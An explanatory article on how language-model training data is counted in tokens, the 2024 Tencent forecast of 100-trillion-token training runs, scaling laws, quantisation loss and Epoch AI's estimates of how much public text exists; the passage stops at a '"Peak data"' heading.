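# Training datasets of 100 trillion tokens: the forecast, the supply of text, and the effects on quantisation and capability

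## What a token count measures and why it matters

Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, measure their training data in tokens. A token is a short piece of text, such as a common word, part of a rarer word, or a punctuation mark. In November 2024, researchers at Tencent AI Lab forecast training on up to 100 trillion tokens in 2025–2026. They also warned that models trained on that much text would lose far more accuracy when compressed. Both claims depend on what the token count includes, which varies between published figures.

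### Tokens, parameters and pretraining

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every token that might come next. Its output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Current models have from a few hundred million to more than a trillion of them. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a computer runs text through the model, compares each prediction with the token that follows, and adjusts the parameters to make the right token slightly more probable. Developers can use almost any text they can find because the text already contains the correct next tokens.

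Researchers score a model's predictions by their loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token. Loss is measured in nats, and lower is better. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5% on the correct token, and a loss of 1.9 nats corresponds to about 15%. Small differences in loss can matter because they apply to every token the model predicts.

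A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens before the model processes it. In English, one token is roughly 0.8 words, or four bytes of plain text, according to *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024). But each developer can build its own tokenizer, and the same text then yields a different count. The tokenizer described in *Motif 3* (2026), Motif Technologies' technical report on a Korean language model, has single tokens for some frequent phrases, such as "of the", and so averages 5.68 bytes per token on English Wikipedia. Four tokenizers from other developers average between 4.51 and 4.73. Motif 3 trained on 12.5 trillion tokens by its own tokenizer's count. From a sample of about 23 megabytes, the company estimates that the same training set would come to more than 15 trillion tokens under any of the other four.

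Which tokenizer gives the lower count depends on the language. On Chinese, three of the four rival tokenizers use fewer tokens than Motif's for the same text. A collection that measures 100 trillion tokens with the Qwen3.5 tokenizer would measure about 79 trillion with Motif's if it were all English encyclopaedia text, and about 118 trillion if it were all Chinese. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) avoids the problem by measuring data in bytes and treating the tokenizer's compression rate as a separate variable. Still, Villalobos and colleagues judge that common tokenizers give broadly similar counts, and an error of a fifth either way is small compared with the ambiguities described below.

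### Raw, filtered, unique and training tokens

Suppose a developer downloads web pages that contain 100 tokens, called raw tokens. Software removes duplicate pages, spam and navigation menus, leaving 20 filtered tokens. The developer puts all of them into the training set, which therefore holds 20 unique tokens, with each text counted once. Training then makes four full passes over the set, called epochs, so the model processes 80 training tokens in total.

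A "100-trillion-token dataset" might mean a crawl of 100 trillion raw tokens that leaves 20 trillion after filtering, 25 trillion unique tokens that the model processes four times, or 100 trillion unique tokens, each processed once. If filtering keeps a fifth of the raw tokens, as in the example, the second would need a crawl of 125 trillion raw tokens and the third would need 500 trillion. Whether the world has enough text for "100 trillion tokens" therefore depends heavily on which of these the speaker means.

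Filtered and unique tokens coincide in the example, but they need not. A table by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, lists the Chinese model Skywork-13B, whose developer assembled about 6 trillion tokens and trained on 3.18 trillion of them, roughly half an epoch. At the other extreme, the European Commission (2025), in the annex to its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, describes a model that made 164 passes over 61 billion tokens, for a total of about 10 trillion training tokens. (The word "epoch" here has nothing to do with the research group's name.)

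Reference works do not share one convention for measuring dataset size. Our World in Data's *Datapoints used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2025) defines training data size as the number of distinct examples, each counted once however often it is used in training. By that definition the Commission's model has a dataset of 61 billion tokens, but estimating its training cost requires the figure of 10 trillion.

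Tokens also don't have to come from human writing. Developers convert images, audio and video into tokens, and a single total may cover all of them. There is no natural way to convert seconds of video into sentences, so Our World in Data advises against direct comparisons across media. A total may also include synthetic text, which a model writes or rewrites for use in training. Motif 3's 12.5 trillion tokens, for example, include synthetic question-and-answer pairs. A developer could therefore reach 100 trillion tokens by adding video and synthetic text, without using more human writing than before.

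Even with all of this specified, a token count does not measure quality. Two datasets of equal size may contain different amounts of repetition and noise, so *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) recommends that researchers report how they selected, filtered and deduplicated their data as well as the number of tokens. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly distinguishes raw tokens from the effective information in them.

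### The scaling law

Why do developers want more tokens at all? Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, showed that loss falls along smooth, predictable curves as models, datasets and computing budgets grow. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula to their final losses:

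L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the loss added by the finite amount of training text. A, B, α and β are constants estimated from experiments. They depend partly on the tokenizer, as Kaplan and colleagues noted of their own earlier fits, so values fitted to one model family need checking before they are used for another.

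In the formula, each doubling of D shrinks the last term by the same proportion, so the absolute gain gets smaller every time, and no amount of text removes the penalty for a small model. The formula also assumes that no text is repeated. Hoffmann and colleagues trained every model in their analysis for less than one epoch, so the number of training tokens equalled the number of unique tokens.

More text costs more computing. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, and the usual estimate of training compute is

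C ≈ 6ND

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter per token. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies by each parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations. Working backwards through the model to find out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The estimate leaves out some of the work of relating tokens to one another, which is a small share of the total unless the model handles very long passages.

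This formula uses training tokens, and substituting unique tokens can change a model's legal position. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that training compute above 10²³ FLOP, together with the ability to generate language, images or video, helps identify a general-purpose model under the AI Act. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 2.6 billion parameters, trained for 164 epochs on 61 billion unique tokens, or about 10 trillion training tokens in total. Its training compute is about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is above the threshold. Counting only the unique tokens would seem to give about 10²¹ FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold.

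### The 20-to-1 rule

A developer with a fixed computing budget has to choose between a bigger model and more text. The compute-optimal choice is the one with the lowest loss. To find it, put D = C/(6N) into the scaling law and look for the N at which L is smallest. The result is a balance:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At this point a 1% increase in parameters and a 1% increase in tokens would reduce the loss equally, so shifting compute from one to the other gains nothing. The best ratio of tokens to parameters, D/N, therefore scales with the compute budget as C^((α−β)/(α+β)). If α and β are nearly equal, the exponent is close to zero and the ratio hardly changes. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) uses this to explain why a single ratio can serve as a rule for models of very different sizes.

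Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split of compute between model size and data in three ways, and each time found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. For a tenfold increase in compute, this means increasing both a little over threefold. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and the dataset only 1.8 times larger. Most of the largest models of the time had followed this older pattern and trained on about 300 billion tokens.

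To test the new estimate, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Its training used the same compute as that of Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, against Gopher's 60.0%, and it needed less compute to run. At 20 tokens per parameter, 100 trillion tokens would suit a model with 5 trillion parameters. Training it would take about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly 5,000 times Chinchilla's training compute.

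Twenty tokens per parameter is a rule of thumb. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reports that other groups have reproduced the finding that parameters and tokens should grow together, but one of them found that better data lowers the best ratio. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) adds that the figure came from a particular model family, tokenizer and mixture of text, and may not fit others. Extrapolation adds to the uncertainty. For a budget of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, *Skaling* (2026) gets about 380 tokens per parameter from the Chinchilla formula, but 20 to 40 from its own law and from estimates that assume no formula.

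### Overtraining and active parameters

In practice, developers go far beyond 20 tokens per parameter. Meta released Llama 2 in 2023 in versions with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, both trained on 2 trillion tokens. The smaller version therefore had about 286 tokens per parameter and the larger about 29. Using more tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal is called overtraining, and it is usually deliberate. Training happens once, but running the model takes compute with every use, and a model with more parameters takes more. A company that expects heavy use is therefore willing to use extra compute in training to get a good small model.

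Developers now commonly train models on many tokens per parameter. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) collected figures for 257 models and found a median of about 6,800 tokens per parameter for models below 1 billion parameters, 1,040 for those between 1 and 10 billion, and 210 for those between 10 and 100 billion. These medians exclude models that use only some of their parameters for each token. A large token count therefore does not imply a large computing budget. A 600-million-parameter model in the Commission's annex was trained on 36 trillion tokens, 26 times as many as Chinchilla, with less than a quarter of Chinchilla's compute.

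By the same arithmetic, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 100 trillion tokens would take 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than the 7.9 × 10²⁴ at which Epoch AI puts the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, from 2024. Compute was therefore no barrier to training a small model on 100 trillion tokens, even when the Tencent researchers made their forecast. It was harder to find that much text and a reason to use it.

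The ratio of tokens to parameters can also depend on which parameters are counted. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its parameters into groups called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few experts for each token. Motif 3 has 384 such experts in most of its layers and uses eight of them for each token, plus one that is always in use. Only 13.2 billion of its 314 billion parameters are active, meaning they are used to process a given token. Its training run therefore used about 40 tokens per parameter, or about 950 per active parameter.

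Training compute depends on the number of active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using the active count in 6ND gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the 3.4 × 10²⁴ in Epoch AI's table. Using the total count would give a result about 18 times too high. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which covers models that anyone can download, also uses active parameters and finds that tokens per active parameter grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022 to 2025.

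### Quantisation

Quantisation, like overtraining, is a way to make a model cheaper to run. It stores the model's numbers with fewer bits. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters fills 140 gigabytes of memory. At 4 bits it needs about 35 gigabytes, so it can run on much cheaper hardware.

The drawback of quantisation is that it rounds the weights. In an invented example with four weights, the permitted values are spread evenly from −0.75 to 0.75, and each weight is rounded to the nearest one. Four bits allow 16 values, spaced 0.1 apart (−0.75, −0.65 and so on), while two bits allow only four values (−0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75).

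| Original weight | At 4 bits | Error | At 2 bits | Error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| −0.31 | −0.35 | 0.04 | −0.25 | 0.06 |
| 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| −0.48 | −0.45 | 0.03 | −0.25 | 0.23 |

The average error rises from 0.03 to 0.15. At 2 bits the second and fourth weights also become identical, which erases any information the model had stored in the difference between them. Real methods choose the permitted values more cleverly, often separately for each small block of weights, but the same trade-off applies. The rise in the model's loss caused by these errors is the quantisation loss.

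Its size depends on when the rounding happens. Post-training quantisation rounds the weights of a finished model. This is quick, and anyone who has the weights can do it, but there is no further training to compensate for the rounding.

Quantisation-aware training simulates rounding during training. The computer makes each prediction with rounded weights, then applies the correction to a more precise copy of them. In the example, the weight of −0.48 rounds to −0.25 at 2 bits. If that value hurts the predictions, training can push the precise copy just past −0.50, so that it rounds to −0.75. Training can therefore find weights that still work after rounding, but the developer has to pay for the training and choose the low-precision format before it ends.

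## The 2024 forecast of 100 trillion training tokens

The forecast takes up two sentences and a footnote in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (Ouyang, Ge and colleagues, 2024). Ouyang, Ge and colleagues had derived a law for how quantisation loss grows with training tokens, and to apply it to future models they had to guess how many tokens those models would be trained on. They plotted the training tokens of leading models with roughly 7 billion parameters and found a nearly 50-fold rise in four years. Based on that trend, they wrote that it was "very likely" that developers would train models on up to 100 trillion tokens in 2025–2026.

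The plot has four data points: 300 billion tokens for a 6.7-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and, for the small versions of Meta's models, 1 trillion for Llama (2023), 2 trillion for Llama 2 (2023) and 15 trillion for Llama 3 (2024). A fifth column, for 2025, has only question marks. Ouyang and colleagues gave no error range.

The wording also varies within the paper. The forecast is for "up to" 100 trillion tokens, but the figure in the abstract is "over 100 trillion", with no date. Read literally, "up to 100 trillion" would be true of any smaller number. A testable version would be that at least one notable model reaches about 100 trillion by the end of 2026. The figure includes repeated and synthetic text because it is a count of training tokens.

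In the footnote, Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged claims that the internet is running out of text, but thought that recent advances in synthetic text made 100 trillion tokens achievable "in the next few years", a looser deadline than 2026. They cited one paper in support, on generating text with a billion invented personas, and three of its authors also co-wrote the forecast. The footnote gives no estimate of how much synthetic text developers could produce or how much a model would learn from it.

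Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2025) published a revised version at a computational linguistics conference the following July. They dropped the subtitle, which had mentioned "100T Training Tokens", but kept the forecast, its dates and the footnote. They also added two limitations of the quantisation law, that they had not studied mixture-of-experts models and that other formulas might fit their measurements. The plot still ended with Llama 3 and the question marks, although Alibaba had by then released Qwen3, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

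### Redoing the extrapolation

Fifty-fold growth in four years is a factor of 50^(1/4), or about 2.7, per year. Meta released Llama 3, trained on 15 trillion tokens, in April 2024. Growing from there to 100 trillion tokens is a 6.7-fold increase, which at 2.7-fold a year takes ln 6.7 / ln 2.7 ≈ 1.9 years, until about March 2026. The forecast therefore follows from the trend if the trend is real.

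Four points are weak evidence of a trend, and growth between these four was uneven. The token count grew about 1.55-fold a year from GPT-3 in May 2020 to the first Llama in February 2023, then 15-fold over the next 14 months. Extending the slower rate from Llama 3 would give 100 trillion tokens in August 2028, while extending the faster one would have given that total by February 2025. The projection also depends on which models are included. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, which Epoch AI lists at 18 trillion tokens, came out in September 2024, two months before the forecast. Growth from Llama 3 to Qwen2.5 was only about 1.5-fold a year.

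Larger samples give steadier estimates, though not the same ones. Villalobos and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of dataset size for about 80 large language models from 2010 to 2024, and found growth of 2.4-fold a year. Epoch AI, where several of them worked, later put the rate for language models at 3.7-fold. An earlier analysis, *Trends in training dataset sizes*, had found 0.2 orders of magnitude a year for language, which is about 1.6-fold. Starting each rate from Llama 3 gives these dates:

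| Growth per year | Source of the rate | Years to 100 trillion | Date |
|---:|---|---:|---|
| 1.6-fold | *Trends in training dataset sizes* | 4.1 | June 2028 |
| 2.4-fold | Villalobos and colleagues | 2.2 | June 2026 |
| 2.7-fold | Ouyang and colleagues | 1.9 | March 2026 |
| 3.7-fold | Epoch AI | 1.5 | September 2025 |

Each single estimate is also highly uncertain. The 95% confidence interval around the 2.4-fold rate runs from 1.9 to 3.0, which puts the date for reaching 100 trillion tokens between January 2026 at the fastest rate and May 2027 at the slowest. Villalobos and colleagues also started from a lower figure, taking 10 trillion tokens as a typical size for the largest datasets of 2024, which adds nearly six months.

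### Why the growth rates differ

Much of the gap between 2.4 and 3.7 probably comes from the choice of models in each sample. Villalobos and colleagues left out GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra because their developers had not published dataset sizes. The table that accompanies the later rate covers about 200 language models up to August 2025, with estimates for closed models. Its largest entry is an estimate of 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, four times the next largest.

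The longer table also contains many small academic experiments. As late as May 2020, the same month as GPT-3, it includes a model trained on fewer than a million words. Such entries become rare after 2020, which raises the average even if nobody builds a larger dataset. The largest datasets grew more slowly than 3.7-fold a year. Excluding the gpt-oss-120b estimate, the record in the table rose from 1 trillion tokens for Google's mT5 in October 2020 to 36 trillion for Qwen3 in April 2025, or about 2.2-fold a year.

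*Trends in training dataset sizes* found a break around 2014–2015, after which language datasets became much larger, but cautioned that this might be an artefact of a small sample. A single trend line through such a break fits neither side well, so the choice of period matters.

According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, even its "confident" records may be off by a factor of three in either direction, and its "speculative" ones by a factor of 30. At 2.4-fold growth a year, a threefold error in the starting point moves the forecast date by 15 months. Villalobos and colleagues also measured dataset size, not training tokens, so their rate would understate the growth in training tokens if developers were increasingly repeating text.

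### Deriving demand from compute

Another way to estimate future datasets is to start from computing budgets. Let r be the number of training tokens per parameter, so that N = D/r. Substituting this into C ≈ 6ND gives C ≈ 6D²/r, and therefore

D = √(rC/6)

Villalobos and colleagues used this formula with Chinchilla's ratio, r = 20. Their projection stayed close to the historical trend until about 2030 and then grew more slowly, because they expected limits on chips, electricity and money to slow the growth of compute.

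Because of the square root, four times the compute requires only twice the text. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020. With a constant r, tokens would then grow by √5, or 2.2-fold a year, close to the historical estimate of 2.4. In open-weight models, however, r has risen 3.1-fold a year. If it had risen as fast in frontier models, their training tokens would have grown by √(5 × 3.1), or 3.9-fold a year. Rising overtraining may account for some of the difference between the older rate and the newer one.

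How much compute 100 trillion tokens requires depends almost entirely on r. For mixture-of-experts models, r and N refer to active parameters.

| Tokens per parameter | Where the ratio comes from | Parameters at 100 trillion tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 20 | Chinchilla | 5 trillion | 3 × 10²⁷ |
| 39 | Llama 3.1-405B | 2.6 trillion | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 120 | Assumption for a large mixture-of-experts model | 830 billion | 5 × 10²⁶ |
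| 400 | DeepSeek-V3 | 250 billion | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 1,875 | Llama 3 8B | 53 billion | 3.2 × 10²⁵ |

The figure of 120 tokens per active parameter is a rough guess for a model that uses an eighth of its parameters for each token. It is about three times the ratio of Llama 3.1-405B, on the view that such models benefit from more text per active parameter. Villalobos and colleagues considered a ratio five times Chinchilla's, or 100 tokens per parameter, reasonable based on how much developers save by running a smaller model. At that ratio, training on 100 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

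Training a model on 100 trillion tokens at Llama 3 8B's ratio of tokens to parameters would take less compute than Meta used to train Llama 3.1-405B in 2024. Chinchilla's ratio implies a much larger model, which would take about 80 times as much compute as Llama 3.1-405B.

With a fixed ratio, the formula can badly underestimate the size of a training dataset. With r = 20, it predicts 11 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta trained on 15.6 trillion. It predicts 3.4 trillion for DeepSeek-V3, which was trained on 14.8 trillion, and 4 trillion for the largest Qwen3 model, which was trained on 36 trillion. The formula with r = 20 is better treated as a lower estimate of demand than as a prediction.

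### The largest training runs

Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. In September 2026 the largest training run known to Epoch AI was for its successor, Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That much compute could train a model on 41 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, or on 100 trillion at 120 tokens per parameter. Both figures assume that all the compute goes into pretraining, but developers now also use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. This training uses little or no collected text.

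OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, probably used more. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI called it the company's largest training run so far, with over 100,000 GPUs at a site in Texas. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) identifies them as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives benchmark scores and prices but no compute figure or token count.

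The hardware still allows a rough estimate of Astra's training compute. A Blackwell GPU can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. If 100,000 of them ran for three months at 40% of that speed, which is typical for a large run, the total would be about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It would be twice that if OpenAI trained at 8 bits, which these chips process faster. At 20 tokens per parameter, the lower total corresponds to 52 trillion tokens and the higher to 73 trillion. At 120 tokens per parameter, the figures are about 126 trillion and 179 trillion. The length of the run and the share of compute that went into pretraining are guesses, so these numbers show only that Astra's compute could have been enough for 100 trillion tokens.

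An outside guess about model size leads to a similar figure. A commenter on *Reevaluating AI 2027*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the big model of 2026 at 10 trillion parameters, 1.3 trillion of them active. Training such a model on 100 trillion tokens, or 77 per active parameter, would take 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Training on 100 trillion tokens at Chinchilla's ratio would take 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is only now becoming practical. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated the largest site's monthly capacity and expected xAI's Colossus 2 to more than double it by the end of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so forty such runs a month come to about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At that rate, the 100-trillion-token run would occupy the entire site for three and a half months. Lee expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin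 to manage over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027, enough to finish the same run in under three weeks.

A company with enough hardware for a larger pretraining run may still choose not to do one. Each GPT model up to GPT-4 had used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue that trend, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains that OpenAI instead trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 and relied more on post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. A projection of OpenAI's demand for text based on its earlier models would therefore have been too high in 2025.

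### Small models, large models and supply

Ouyang and colleagues based their trend on small models, which cost the least to train on extra text. The models in their plot barely changed in size, so nearly all the growth in training tokens came from a higher ratio of tokens to parameters, which rose from about 45 for the GPT-3 version to 1,875 for Llama 3 8B. The ratio has risen much less for large models. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Meta overtrained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 by a factor of nearly 100, relative to Chinchilla's ratio, and the 70-billion-parameter version by only 10. For Llama 3.1-405B the factor is about two. Villalobos and colleagues attribute this pattern to cost, since extra tokens are much more expensive for a model already near the limit of its developer's budget.

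But the token counts hardly differ across that family. Meta trained the two smaller models on about 15 trillion tokens and the largest on 15.6 trillion. A developer that has collected and cleaned a dataset can use it for models of every size, so the small-model trend was a fair guide to large models in 2024. It becomes less reliable if compute starts to limit how many tokens the largest models can process. Training a 405-billion-parameter model on 100 trillion tokens would take 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, over six times what Meta used but well below Grok 4's total.

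A more serious weakness is that neither the trend nor the compute formula accounts for the supply of text. Every point in the plot represents text that a developer had already found, and use can grow 2.7-fold a year until the stock runs out. The formula gives the amount of text a developer would want for a given budget, whether or not that much exists. *Slowdown After 2028*, another forum post, predicts that natural text will run out around 2029. That would be late enough for the forecast to hold, but Ouyang and colleagues made no such estimate themselves, and in a footnote they rely on synthetic text to fill any gap.

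## Epoch AI's estimate of how much public text exists

Epoch AI published the best-known estimate of that supply in November 2022 and revised it heavily in June 2024, five months before the Tencent forecast. Its researchers estimated how much public text people have written and projected how fast training datasets would grow, to find the year in which the datasets would be as large as the supply.

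### From web pages to tokens

Nobody outside the search companies can count the web's pages directly, so Villalobos and colleagues began with the indexed web, the pages that search engines list. They put Google's index at 250 billion pages and the average page at 7,000 bytes of plain text. (With its code and scripts, a page is 10 to 20 times larger.) At four bytes per token, the stock is

250 billion × 7,000 / 4 ≈ 438 trillion tokens

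The published median is higher, at 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. To simulate the total, Villalobos and colleagues gave each input a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, drew random values for all the inputs many times, and took the median of the resulting totals. The median is probably higher because of the range for bytes per token, which runs from 2 to 5, since varying the inputs does not by itself raise the median. A log-normal distribution with that range has its median at √(2 × 5), or about 3.2 bytes, and dividing by 3.2 instead of 4 gives about 550 trillion tokens. Such a wide range is reasonable because the four-byte rule describes English prose, while GPT-2's tokenizer averages only about 2.5 characters per token on computer code and 2.2 on mathematics problems.

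Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that most open training sets start from, contains about 75 billion distinct web addresses. The same arithmetic gives 131 trillion raw tokens, close to the published median of 130 trillion (95% interval 100 to 260 trillion). The archive has over 250 billion pages, which matches Google's 250 billion only by coincidence, and many of them are repeat copies from the same address.

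A second method estimates the total from how much text people upload. Using statistics from large online platforms, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that internet users uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024. They assumed that output per user stays constant, scaled the figure by the number of users in each year, and added up the years. The result for the whole web is 3,100 trillion tokens, or about ten years of uploads at the 2024 rate. This total includes text behind logins and on pages since deleted, so it is only an upper bound on the indexed web.

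### Private text, images and video

Much of the text outside the indexed web is on closed platforms such as Facebook. Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much there is by dividing the text on one platform by that platform's share of web traffic. Facebook's 3 billion users write on average one post and five comments a month, which comes to roughly 100 trillion tokens over ten years. Facebook has 3.6% of web traffic, which implies 3,000 trillion tokens across all platforms. The same calculation for Reddit gives 140 trillion. The published figure of 760 trillion is the geometric mean of four such estimates, and the researchers expect it to be right only to within a factor of ten.

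Private messages are a stock of similar size. Meta's messaging apps carried 100 billion messages a day in 2020, which Epoch AI converted to 165 trillion tokens a year and more than 1,000 trillion in total. It appears to have multiplied by 0.8 words per token instead of dividing, which gave 4.5 tokens for an average message of 5.66 words. Dividing gives about 7 tokens per message, or nearly 260 trillion a year. Email might add 625 trillion tokens a year if a tenth of emails are unique.

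| Stock | Median (trillion tokens) | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100–260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130–2,100 |
| Closed platforms | 760 | Within a factor of ten |
| Messaging apps | Over 1,000 | Not given |
| Whole web | 3,100 | 1,900–5,200 |
| Images | 300 | Not given |
| Video | 1,350 | Not given |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some text twice. A developer also could not simply buy the private text, because it is split among competing companies and Villalobos and colleagues judged that training on it would gravely violate users' privacy. Social media posts are also probably worse training material than web pages. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that even if a developer obtained everything, it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half.

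Estimates for images and video depend on how many text tokens an image or a second of video is worth, which is poorly known. Villalobos and colleagues valued an image at 30 tokens, a compromise between an estimate of three and the hundreds that image encoders often use. They say they also valued a second of video at 30 tokens, but their total of 1,350 trillion fits a rate of 10. At 30, it would be about 4,000 trillion. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, published later in 2024, assumed 22 tokens per image or second of video, with a range of 2 to 290. It counted about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, which together come to roughly 400 trillion tokens. The same report estimates public audio at 50 to 100 trillion tokens.

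Paying people to write more would not help much either. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, or about 88 trillion tokens. Their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

### How much of the text is good enough

Most web text makes poor training material. Villalobos and colleagues were 95% confident that developers could use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without a significant loss of performance. Applying that share to the raw stocks gives the number of tokens in one pass over the good text:

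| Raw stock (trillion tokens) | 10% kept | 20% kept | 40% kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Common Crawl (130) | 13 | 26 | 52 |
| Indexed web (510) | 51 | 102 | 204 |

The middle column uses the midpoint of the range on a logarithmic scale. At that share, a training set of 100 trillion unique tokens would need nearly every good page in Google's index. Common Crawl alone could not supply that many tokens, even at a 40% share.

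Training for several epochs stretches the supply further. Muennighoff and colleagues had fitted a scaling law to models trained this way and estimated that repetition could make a dataset worth at most 3 to 15 times its size in fresh text. Villalobos and colleagues cut the upper figure to 5, because reaching 15 would take a very large number of inefficient passes. With midpoints for both adjustments, the calculation is

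510 trillion × 0.2 × 3.9 ≈ 400 trillion

Epoch AI calls this the effective stock, meaning the amount of fresh text that would train an equally good model in a single pass. The unique text behind it is about 100 trillion tokens, and the number of training tokens would exceed 400 trillion, because each further pass improves the model less than the one before. By the same calculation, Common Crawl has an effective stock of about 100 trillion tokens.

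Epoch AI's central estimate varies between its publications. In a summary on its website, Villalobos and colleagues give 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* starts with about 500 trillion tokens, keeps a fifth of them, and multiplies by five to account for repeated training on the same text, so the total remains about 500 trillion. Both central estimates are well above the 100 trillion training tokens in the Tencent forecast, provided that developers can collect text from across the indexed web.

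### When the text would run out

To project demand, Villalobos and colleagues gave equal weight to the historical growth in datasets and the growth that computing budgets would allow. Their median estimate for when one training run would use the entire effective stock is 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. At 2.4-fold growth a year, datasets would grow from 10 trillion tokens in 2024 to 400 trillion in 4.2 years, which also gives 2028. Training a compute-optimal model on that much text would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

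Overtraining brings forward the date when the stock is used up. At five times the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, the same compute processes √5, or about 2.2, times as many tokens. That is almost a year's growth in dataset size, and it moves the median date to 2027. At 100 times the optimal ratio, the date was 2025. The researchers thought this much overtraining could be profitable under some assumptions about demand. No dataset Epoch AI had listed by August 2025 was as large as the stock. Even the dataset for gpt-oss-120b, which Epoch AI estimated at 150 trillion tokens, is half the lowest central estimate of the stock.

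After using all the text, a developer could still make progress for a time by enlarging the model while keeping the dataset fixed. For a dataset of 300 trillion tokens, Villalobos and colleagues calculated that this could bring gains equivalent to scaling up compute-optimal training by up to a further 100 times. Enlarging the model this way would take 100 to 1,000 times more compute and could sustain slowing progress for three to six years.

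The first version of the estimate was much more pessimistic. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) separated high-quality from low-quality text. They expected developers to use up the high-quality stock before 2026, with median estimates in 2024, and the low-quality stock between 2030 and 2050. They assumed that high-quality training data was about half web text and half curated material such as books and scientific papers, and that only about 10 trillion tokens of it existed.

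Two findings raised the estimate from 10 trillion tokens to between 100 and 250 trillion. Penedo and colleagues showed that carefully filtered web text could outperform curated collections, which raised the estimate of good text fivefold. Muennighoff and colleagues' work on repetition raised it by another factor of two to five. The old dates were still circulating in April 2024, when Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* reported that Stanford's AI Index was warning of a shortage within months, while Epoch AI was already preparing a revision that allowed five or six more years.

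In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* again put the stock of public human text at 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens and said that the largest training runs could use all of it before 2030. It estimated that training datasets were growing 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, starting from Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens in April 2025, datasets would reach 400 trillion tokens in about September 2027. But Epoch AI expected growth in human-written data to slow as developers moved compute into reasoning training, which needs less human-written text. It thought that images, video and synthetic text could keep datasets growing until 2030. The 2026 work listed on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page deals mainly with chips, data centres and spending, and includes no new estimate of the text stock.

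### "Peak data"

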